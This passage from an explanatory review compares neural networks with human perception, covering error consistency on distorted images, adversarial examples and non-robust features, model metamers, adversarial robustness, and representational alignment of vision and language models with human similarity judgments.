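| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Vision transformer with 22 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
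| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

Just shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's, and blurring them worked slightly better. For the last row, the researchers used an algorithm to search for the filter that gave the highest error consistency, and the result was a form of blur. They trained and tested this filter on the same images, so its small lead over ordinary blur may be due to overfitting. Blur also helped most of the other models they tried.

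They trace the effect to human eyesight. During a brief glance, people are much less sensitive to fine detail than to coarse patterns, and the best blur closely matched the known sensitivity curve for 200-millisecond viewing. A filter built directly from that curve gave an error consistency of 0.365.

Blurring the images left the model's weights unchanged, so the rule OpenCLIP had learned was more human-like than its original score suggested. Part of the apparent difference in generalization arose because the network received detail that people did not have time to pick up. However, a classifier in ordinary use receives unblurred images, so it will keep using the fine detail and make the same errors as the version that scored 0.28.

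The size of the remaining gap depends on the estimate of human-to-human error consistency. Blur reduced OpenCLIP's gap from 0.15 to 0.06 if we use the 0.43 that Wolff and colleagues give. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts the human value at about 0.39, which would leave a gap of only 0.02.

A network can also have a higher kappa with people than they have with each other. Suppose three people each fail on the same 10 hard images out of 100, and each also fails, through lapses, on 10 images that the other two get right. Any two of them have a kappa of 0.375. A network that failed only on the 10 hard images would have a kappa of about 0.62 with each of them. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the best possible score on the whole benchmark is 0.674, for an imaginary observer with an accuracy of 67%. They also found that the OpenCLIP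 models tended to be most consistent with people when their accuracy matched people's. They argue that this trade-off between accuracy and consistency doesn't come only from the formula, because a network that is more accurate than people must be using information that people don't use.

Blur accounts for Imagen's advantage, but the training objective may still have some effect. Chang Ortega and colleagues tested it separately by training eleven networks with the same architecture and data. The probability of an image x together with its label y splits into two parts:

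log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part of the training objective rewards correct labels, and the second rewards a good model of what images look like. The researchers varied the weight on the second part from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). Error consistency was highest near the middle of the range, though even the best mixture scored below Imagen. The training objective can therefore affect how human-like a network's errors are.

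### Mild and severe distortions

A benchmark average combines images that are barely altered with images that nobody can recognize. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped 14 of the 17 datasets by how difficult people found each distortion at each strength. They first converted accuracy a to a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), and then calculated

difficulty score = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without

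Without distortion, people's mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced people to 50% correct, a logit of 0, would score −2.14/0.28, or about −7.6. The scores fell into four groups, and the researchers set aside the hardest group, in which people were only guessing.

One study tested 31 models and combined error consistency with a second measure, which counts how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong category. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers. Under severe distortion, vision transformers were more human-like, and on heavily blurred or noisy images the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Vision-language models did well under both mild and severe distortion, but they had also trained on far more images, so the result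 does not show that language was responsible.

No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. This is compatible with the 0.37 for blurred images, because Xu and colleagues tested the models without a blur filter and their score also considered which wrong answer was chosen. The reversal makes it hard to use a human-likeness score as a forecast, since a network can resemble people under mild distortion and lose the resemblance as the distortion gets worse. People also agreed less with one another on severely distorted images, so there was less of a single human response for a network to match.

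### Which categories observers confuse

Two observers have perfect error consistency if they fail on exactly the same images, even if their wrong answers are completely different. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) examined which wrong answers people and convolutional networks gave for images with twelve kinds of distortion.

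The 16 categories form 120 pairs, and each pair can be confused in two directions. An observer might call a cat a dog 20% of the time and a dog a cat 6% of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points. On average, people showed some difference between the two directions in 71.2% of pairs, and networks in 53.5%. Where there was a difference, it averaged 4.2 points for people and 14.1 points for networks, so the networks' errors were lopsided in fewer pairs but by more than three times as much.

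The three standard networks were about as accurate as people, yet their confusions covered even fewer pairs (about 45%), so greater accuracy does not explain the difference. The networks' most common wrong answer also changed more from one distortion to another than people's did. Knowing that a network tended to mistake noisy images for one category would give little basis for guessing its most common mistake on rotated images.

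Training on distorted images did not produce the human pattern. It weakened the lopsided confusions to 3.0 points in one group of networks and 2.5 in another, both below the human level, but these confusions still covered only 50.3% and 58.3% of pairs. These networks were more accurate than people, and an observer that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to confuse any given pair, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with standard networks.

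Caglar and colleagues also tested models that rank among the most human-like in error consistency, including CLIP. For this analysis they combined answers across distortion strengths, which raises the number of pairs with some difference. People's confusions then covered 92.3% of pairs and the models' covered 49.5%. So knowing that a model fails on roughly the same images as people isn't enough to predict which wrong answers it will give.

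### Equal accuracy, different failures

A network that matches people's accuracy on distorted images works about as well as human vision under those conditions, but it may still rely on different information. For observers with 80% accuracy, the formula gives the chance that a second observer fails on an image that one person got wrong. If the second observer is also a person, the chance is about 54%, using the human-to-human kappa of 0.43. For OpenCLIP it is about 42%, or 50% with blurred images. For a network with ResNet-50's kappa on the conflict images it would be 25%, barely above the overall failure rate of 20%. These figures are illustrative, because real accuracies vary between distortions, but they show that even a perfectly human-like network would be hard to predict from one person's answers.

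It can also be useful for a network to fail on different images than people do. If a person and a network are each 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 4% of images, compared with 9% at a kappa of 0.31. A person checking the network's labels would therefore catch more of its mistakes if the errors were unrelated, though they would find those mistakes harder to predict.

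Claims that networks "beat" people on distorted images are based on what people can recognize in a fifth of a second. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time, but the benchmark does not yet measure how much better. Longer viewing would also make kappa harder to interpret, because people move their eyes, start to reason about what they see, and make fewer errors, a larger share of which are random lapses. The best filter would probably change too, since people's sensitivity to fine detail increases with viewing time. The finding that blur makes networks more human-like therefore applies to brief glances.

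The distortions may also be closer to the training data of the newest models in these studies than to that of the older ones. The benchmark's designers chose them to be out of distribution for networks trained on ImageNet. A training set of hundreds of millions of web pictures probably includes many grey or low-contrast photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues note about CLIP, though it is less likely to include the stranger distortions. Some of a newer model's accuracy may come from training on similar images, and that part is weak evidence of what the model would do with images unlike any it was trained on.

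## Adversarial examples and the features networks use

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. The researchers who blurred and rotated photographs, by contrast, weren't trying to defeat any particular network. An adversarial change can be too faint for people to notice, yet the network may give the wrong label with high confidence. Some researchers conclude that networks don't share human concepts, while others think the difference lies mostly in what people can see.

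### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input number, such as a pixel's brightness, by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, its weights have an average size of 0.1, and a score above zero means "cat". An attacker adds 0.01 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by only 0.001 on average, but together the 10,000 changes raise it by 10. In general, the score rises by εmn, where ε is the change to each input, m the average size of the weights and n the number of inputs.

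Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1, changes with random signs typically shift the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000, or 0.1. The attacker's changes shift it a hundred times as much, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which still leaves the digits readable. Deep networks are not linear, but many of their components are close to it, which makes them easier to train. An attacker can therefore treat the network as linear around a given image x:

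x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the network's error on the correct label, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which that error changes with each pixel. With ε = 0.007, this method changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every image they tried, and AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large, which made the digits hard for people to read, left accuracy at 51%.

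Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others, including some trained on entirely different images. In one pair of digit networks, examples made for the smaller network fooled the slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, and examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise larger than the adversarial changes fooled neither. The linear explanation shows how small changes can have large effects, but not why separately trained networks would share the same weak points.

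### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks share them because they learn the same real patterns from the data. In their framework, a feature f is any function that gives an image a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

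average of y · f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change δ to every image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but small changes to an image can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards features for how well they predict the label, whether or not they are robust, so it gives ears or a tail no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

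To test whether such patterns exist, the team made training sets in which only the invisible changes matched the labels. For example, they took a picture of a dog, altered it until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person it was still obviously a dog. They trained a new network on thousands of these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

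| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks had learned to recognize real cats by training on pictures that contained no visible cats, so the invisible patterns in those pictures must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and help predict the label.

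The last row is also a test of inductive bias. In that version, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "bird". A network could then fit the training set either by following the invisible patterns or by learning that things that look like dogs are called "cat". These rules conflict on an ordinary photograph of a cat, which the visible rule would label "bird". A network that used only the visible rule would get almost every test image wrong, so 43.7% accuracy means that the network often followed the invisible patterns. However, the attack had made these patterns especially strong in the training images, so the result does not show how much a normally trained network relies on them.

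Robust features may have leaked into the randomly labelled set, because the alterations could add faint visible traces of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's analysis, which found that such leakage could account for only a small amount of accuracy. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new network could not learn to classify well from those examples. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network.

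In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features. They rebuilt each training image to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, one trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network that resisted attacks fairly well, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

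A high test score is therefore weak evidence of human-like concepts, as with the network that sorted cows from camels by camera noise. The results also suggest that networks may have made such similar errors on distorted images partly because they had learned the same invisible features. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment does not show whether invisible features remain useful out of distribution.

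### Do the same images fool people?

If adversarial changes contain real information about a category, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made their test as favourable to this idea as they could. They designed the changes to fool ten networks at once, several of which they had given a first layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. They also let each pixel change by up to 32 of its 255 brightness levels. People can notice changes that large, but the changes don't make a cat look like a dog on careful inspection.

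The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns, and chose between two categories (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. The alterations may have just made the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also tested control images in which each alteration was turned upside down before being added. The flipped alterations had the same overall strength but fooled test networks less than 1.5% of the time. Of the 35 participants, 22 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on these controls.

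In another condition, neither available answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. People picked the targeted category more than half the time in all three groups of images, so the alterations biased their choices towards that category. People given unlimited time were generally not fooled.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even though neither looked like one. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels. This is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity to these alterations,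 but a slight preference in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than a network's confident change of label.

### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people can predict how a network will label a strange image. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants. The first used 48 "fooling" images, abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants saw AlexNet's label beside a random label from the set and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images.

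People may have relied on superficial clues, since an orange blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. But they still preferred AlexNet's first choice for 71% of the images when the alternative was its second choice, such as "pretzel". Another group picked from all 48 labels, and for 63% of the images AlexNet's label was among the group's five most popular answers, compared with about 10% by chance. Results were similar when the researchers asked participants what the image showed, so the agreement was not limited to guessing a machine's answer.

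Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data and ran five new experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had reported, and that it depended on which images the researchers chose and which labels they offered. For some well-known methods of making adversarial images, people did not agree with the networks at all.

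The way Zhou and Firestone summarized their results helps explain the disagreement. They reported that 88% of participants did better than chance when choosing from 48 labels. But someone guessing at random would match AlexNet on about one image in 48, so a person who matched it on two in 48 would count as above chance. A large majority can therefore be above chance even if each of them disagrees with the network on most images.

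Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They argued that people can decipher adversarial images when the changes are visible and fool many networks. They also pointed out that people distinguish between looking like something and being it, as when they see a dog's shape in a cloud without thinking it is a dog. An image classifier's output is only a label, which can't convey that difference. This could explain some strange labels for abstract patterns, but not why invisible changes cause a classifier to mislabel an obvious panda.

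### Model metamers

Adversarial examples show that networks respond to changes people ignore, and model metamers test whether networks also ignore changes people find obvious. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made each metamer by adjusting noise until it produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image did. The network's later layers then respond to the two almost identically. If the network ignored only what people ignore, the metamer of a dog photograph should still look like a dog to people.

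People often could not recognize metamers made from the late layers of image and sound networks, whether the networks were trained with or without labels. Other networks often failed to recognize them too, which shows that each network ignores some information that the task does not require it to ignore. Networks therefore differ in what they discard, even though they share the invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues found. People can easily see the differences between a metamer and the original photograph, so limited human eyesight cannot explain this result.

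### Robust networks and human judgment

Adversarial training brings networks closer to people on both tests. It made metamers easier for people to recognize, though Feather and colleagues still found a gap. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small alterations designed with ordinary networks left people's labels stable, but alterations of similar size designed with adversarially trained networks strongly changed what people reported seeing and could steer them towards a chosen category.

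Human perception is therefore less stable than researchers had assumed. Attacks designed with ordinary networks had missed the small image changes that affect people. Gaziv and colleagues describe their own estimates of the effect as lower bounds, because their networks are imperfect models of human vision. The finding also makes adversarial examples harder to define. If an alteration makes most people see a bird where they had seen a dog, a network that answers "bird" may not be making a mistake.

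Robust networks are not human-like in every respect, as their weak results on ordinary distortions showed. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that studies using Cohen's kappa still find differences between the errors of robust networks and human errors. There is also some evidence that making networks more human-like can make them more robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, networks trained to match activity in the human visual system became more robust, and the gain was larger when they were trained to match areas at later stages of visual processing.

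In 2022, Jones and colleagues found that robust ImageNet networks had very similar internal representations. They proposed, roughly, that robustness leaves only one good way to classify images, which would let researchers study one robust network and apply the results to all of them. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this idea on more datasets. On ordinary images, the more robust the networks were, the less often two of them gave the same label, and the small differences in their accuracy did not explain this. Their representations became more similar with robustness on ImageNet, but not consistently on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class version of ImageNet.

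Klabunde and colleagues traced the conflicting labels to the final layer, which turns a network's representation into a label. Retraining only that layer made the networks agree more often. They also found more agreement between robust networks on images rebuilt to contain mainly the features one of them used. So adversarial training narrows the range of features networks rely on, but knowing how one robust network classifies an image is not enough to predict how another will classify it.

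### How robust networks are now

Researchers measure robustness by the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under a set of strong attacks. This share is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail. On CIFAR-10, the usual test allows each pixel to change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. An ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images scores 0% on this test.

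Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that classified about 74% of attacked images correctly. They estimated that larger networks, more data and better artificial training images would raise this accuracy only to around 90%, and that getting close to that limit would take an impractical amount of computation. From a small test, they estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks had altered the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The realistic target is therefore below 100%, but the best networks were still well short of it.

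More recent work suggests that the remaining gap is not just a matter of a few unlucky images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident that it showed, say, a cat. They then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

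d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples varied equally in three directions and not at all in any other, d would be 3.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of images varies in, was about 10 for natural photographs of a class. It was about 3,060 for images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to the class, and still about 250 for the most robust networks. The images CLIP matched to a caption varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the figure was about the same whether the caption described a bedroom or was a string of random letters. Most of the samples looked like noise to people. Some from the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer, but only in the classes with the fewest dimensions.

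A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, which would explain why an attacker only ever needs to change an image slightly. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as this explanation predicts. This is only a correlation, though, and adversarial training could cause both the lower dimension and the robustness.

The method may also exaggerate the contrast. The samples began as noise that already varied in every direction, and an ordinary network needs only a small change to classify them as cats. The figure of 3,060 shows that images the network confidently classifies as cats lie close to almost any noise image, but not that a typical image it classifies as a cat looks like noise. The comparison set was also narrower than the set of images people recognize as cats, which includes cartoons and photographs with faint noise added.

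### Alien concepts or an exploitable channel?

Goodfellow and colleagues compared a trained network to a "Potemkin village", meaning that it performs convincingly on ordinary images without having learned the real concepts. On this view, a network that calls noise a cat never had the human concept of a cat. The unrecognizable metamers and the huge sets of accepted images are the best evidence for this view.

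The opposing view is that a network can have roughly the human concept but detect it in a way that an attacker can exploit. Zhou and Firestone suggested that people may miss the panda's alterations because of the limits of their eyes, not because they categorize animals differently. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers a similar explanation for non-robust features, which may be real signals too fine or too widely spread across an image for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) locates the weakness inside the network. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Many small changes to unrelated features can then add up to a false signal for "cat". The network's concept of a cat could therefore be much like ours and still be easily triggered by changes that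 have nothing to do with cats.

Much of this dispute comes from mixing two kinds of evidence. Average-case evidence concerns how often a network errs on inputs drawn from some distribution, such as photographs with random noise. Worst-case evidence concerns whether any allowed change to an input causes an error:

average-case error = average of error(x)

worst-case error = average of max over δ of error(x + δ)

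The digit network kept 51% accuracy under heavy noise but fell to 0% under a much smaller attack. A network could agree with people on nearly every photograph they ever took and still have an adversarial example a small change away from each one. Vulnerability to attack is therefore weak evidence about how a network treats unfamiliar inputs that weren't chosen to fool it. The worst case matters when something searches for it, such as an attacker or an optimization process that exploits errors in a learned goal.

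Ilyas and colleagues' experiment gives the alien view some average-case support, because their networks used features invisible to people to classify ordinary, unaltered photographs. The worst-case comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient and search directly for its weak points, but nobody can do this with a human brain. People have faced only alterations designed for networks, and those became much more effective on people when Gaziv and colleagues used networks that resemble human vision more closely. Nobody knows how people would fare against an attack designed for their own brains.

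## Representational alignment: comparing internal similarity with human judgment

Two observers can both call an animal a wolf, though one sees it as similar to a dog and the other as similar to a bear. Researchers therefore compare internal representations as well as labels, checking whether the things a network represents as similar are the things people judge to be similar. The degree to which two systems agree on this is their representational alignment. It matters for generalization because learners tend to extend what they learn about one item to similar ones. If a network represents dogs as close to cats and far from cars, training it on dogs will probably change its responses to cats more than its responses to cars.

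### Measuring similarity with a dog, a cat and a car

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, x and y, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The table gives invented similarities for three pictures. The network's embeddings of the dog and the car might be close together because both pictures show a street.

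| Pair | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dog and car | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cat and car | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the others. The network's choice is the picture left over once the two it represents as most similar are paired. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of these triplets on which the network's choice matches the person's. If the person picks a car and the network's choice is a cat, for example, that triplet counts as a mismatch. Random guessing scores one third on average.

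Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead correlates the two columns of the table. The person and the network rank the first two pairs in opposite order but give the third the same rank, so Spearman's rho is 0.5. The network fails the odd-one-out trial but still gets a positive RSA score.

Odd-one-out accuracy ignores how close the decision was. The network would make the same choice whether its similarity for the dog and the car was 0.51 or 0.99. RSA uses every pair, but when it uses a rank correlation, it also ignores the size of the differences. Neither measure shows why two items are similar. A person might group the dog with the cat because both are animals, while a network might do so because both are furry.

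Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does take the size of the differences into account. Let X and Y hold the two systems' embeddings, with one row per item and the average of each column subtracted:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of embeddings is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, so it doesn't depend on which units carry the information.

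A fourth method, regression, compares networks with brains. Researchers record people's brain activity as they look at pictures, often with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. They then find the weighted sum of the network's features that best predicts the activity at each point in the brain, and test its predictions on new pictures. The regression can give a large weight to a feature that barely affects the network's output, so the accuracy of these predictions doesn't measure how much the network relies on each feature.

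RSA can also understate agreement, because two observers may use the same properties but weight them differently. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had vision-language models rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs. They converted the ratings into positions in an eight-dimensional space and aligned it with a space based on human judgments. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation with people was 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red-green hue. When the model's space was given ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the model did represent hue, though less prominently. In a standard model of categorization, GPT-4o's space predicted people's classifications of rocks better than the human space did. This may be because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human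 space noisy.

### What makes vision models more human-like

Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart and colleagues gathered millions of online judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. Some triplets are easy, such as cat, dog and candelabra, but others, such as knife, table and candelabra, have no obvious answer. From 1,000 triplets, each judged by 25 people, the researchers estimated that even a perfect model could match only about 67.2% of individual choices. A model's accuracy is therefore best judged on a scale from 33.3%, the rate expected from random guessing, to 67.2%.

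*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of vision models with these choices. Better classifiers were hardly more human-like, with a correlation of only 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy. Changing a network's size or architecture had almost no effect, but the training data and objective mattered much more. Models trained on captioned images or on very large, varied collections were closer to people than models trained on ImageNet. By contrast, Hermann and colleagues found that the objective made little difference to texture bias.

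A network may also contain human-like structure that its raw similarities hide. To look for it, Muttenthaler and colleagues used linear probing, which stretches, shrinks and mixes a network's features with a table of weights, W. They chose W to make people's choices as probable as possible under this rule, where S is the similarity after the transformation:

p(car is the odd one out) = exp(S_dog,cat / T) / [exp(S_dog,cat / T) + exp(S_dog,car / T) + exp(S_cat,car / T)]

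T controls how decisive the choice is, and this study in effect set it to 1. With the person's similarities from the table, the probability of choosing the car is 46% when T is 1 and 99% when T is 0.1.

Every model trained on captions scored between 60% and 61.5% on pictures left out of the fitting, or about 80% of the way from chance to the ceiling. Training set size made little difference, though it ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. An embedding fitted directly to people's choices reached about 64%, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap. The same transformation also improved agreement in two other experiments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so its benefits were not specific to one task. Networks still did worse on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty than on animals and food, which they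 represented much as people do.

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that the THINGS choices mostly reflect broad categories, because three random objects rarely belong to the same category. For *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected a new set of choices to test finer distinctions as well. Coarse triplets mixed very different categories, fine triplets came from a single category, and class-boundary triplets tested where one category ends and another begins.

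They also tried to make the models more human-like with a method called AligNet. They fitted a large "teacher" model to the THINGS choices, including how uncertain people were, and used it to generate similarity judgments for triplets of ImageNet photographs. They then fine-tuned other models to reproduce these judgments. The table gives the range of odd-one-out accuracy across models.

| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
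|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The biggest gap was at the coarse level, where the weakest model had been barely better than chance. One vision transformer had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and AligNet moved them closer to other animals. Some scores exceed the agreement among people because the majority's choice counted as correct, and individuals sometimes disagree with the majority. The models also became less certain about the coarse triplets that people took longer to judge, and the correlation between model uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

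### From similarity to learning

People learn nothing new in an odd-one-out task, so it tests generalization only indirectly. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had people learn a rule from pictures. In one task, 91 participants decided which of two dinosaurs would like each pictured object as a gift. The answer depended on a single property, such as how metallic the object was, which participants had to discover from feedback. In the other task, 82 participants chose between two pictures to earn rewards that depended on the same kind of property. No picture appeared twice, so participants had to generalize on every trial.

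The researchers then took embeddings from 86 pretrained networks and trained simple linear learners on the same trials. They scored each network by how well its learner predicted people's choices:

McFadden's R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

L is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gave higher probability to the choices people made. A model that predicts no better than chance scores 0.

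CLIP models took the top seven places in the gift task and the top six in the reward task. In the gift task, sixteen networks predicted people's choices better than the property that actually determined the answers, and fourteen of them were CLIP models. To do this, a network has to predict some of people's mistakes as well as their successes. Networks trained on more images also predicted people better (a correlation of 0.52), as did larger networks (0.48). The correlation with size conflicts with the odd-one-out results, but these networks differed in many ways, and large networks often train on more images.

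Demircan and colleagues also tested networks that other researchers had adjusted to be more human-like, using three methods that did not include AligNet. None of the methods consistently improved the predictions. A network can therefore become more similar to people on one measure without better predicting how they learn.

### Concepts learned from text

Language models allow a different test, because a model trained only on text has never processed an image of a dog or a car. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a "reverse dictionary" task. The prompt pairs a few descriptions with words, then gives a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model has to supply the word. The researchers used the model's internal state at the end of the new description as its representation of the concept.

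They mainly tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The similarities between its representations correlated at 0.776 with human ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed embedding. On the THINGS triplets, Llama matched 52.4% of people's choices, about 56% of the way from chance to the ceiling, even though people had seen photographs and the model had only descriptions. A model can evidently learn a good deal about how people organize everyday objects just from predicting text.

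Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found a weaker match within categories. They digitized psychological studies from the 1970s in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories; a robin, for example, is a typical bird and a bat an unusual one. The researchers grouped the embeddings of more than 40 language models into clusters and compared these with the human categories. Agreement reached about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. That could affect generalization, since people extend a newly learned property more readily from a typical member of a category than from an unusual one.

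Shani and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score any way of grouping items by a cost:

cost = I(X; C) + β × average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group

I(X; C) = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

Here n is the number of items, n_c is the number in group c, and β is the weight given to the distances. I(X; C) is how much information the groups keep about individual items. Eight animals in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and eight separate groups give 3 bits. Larger groups compress more, but their items are less alike. The models' clusters had lower (better) scores than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept a worse score in exchange for flexibility.

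The comparison may favour the models because the researchers formed the clusters with k-means, which looks for groups with small squared distances to their centres, and those distances are the second part of the objective. The low typicality correlations came from the models' input layers, which store the same embedding for a word whatever its context. Xu and colleagues used later layers and full descriptions, so the two studies are compatible. A model may match people's broad categories and many of their similarity ratings but still differ from them on which birds are most typical.

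### Whether models converge on one representation

Xu and colleagues also found that the better language models were at the dictionary task, the more alike their representations were. This fits the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. If the hypothesis were true, and human brains had converged on the same representation, models would become more human-like just by becoming more capable.

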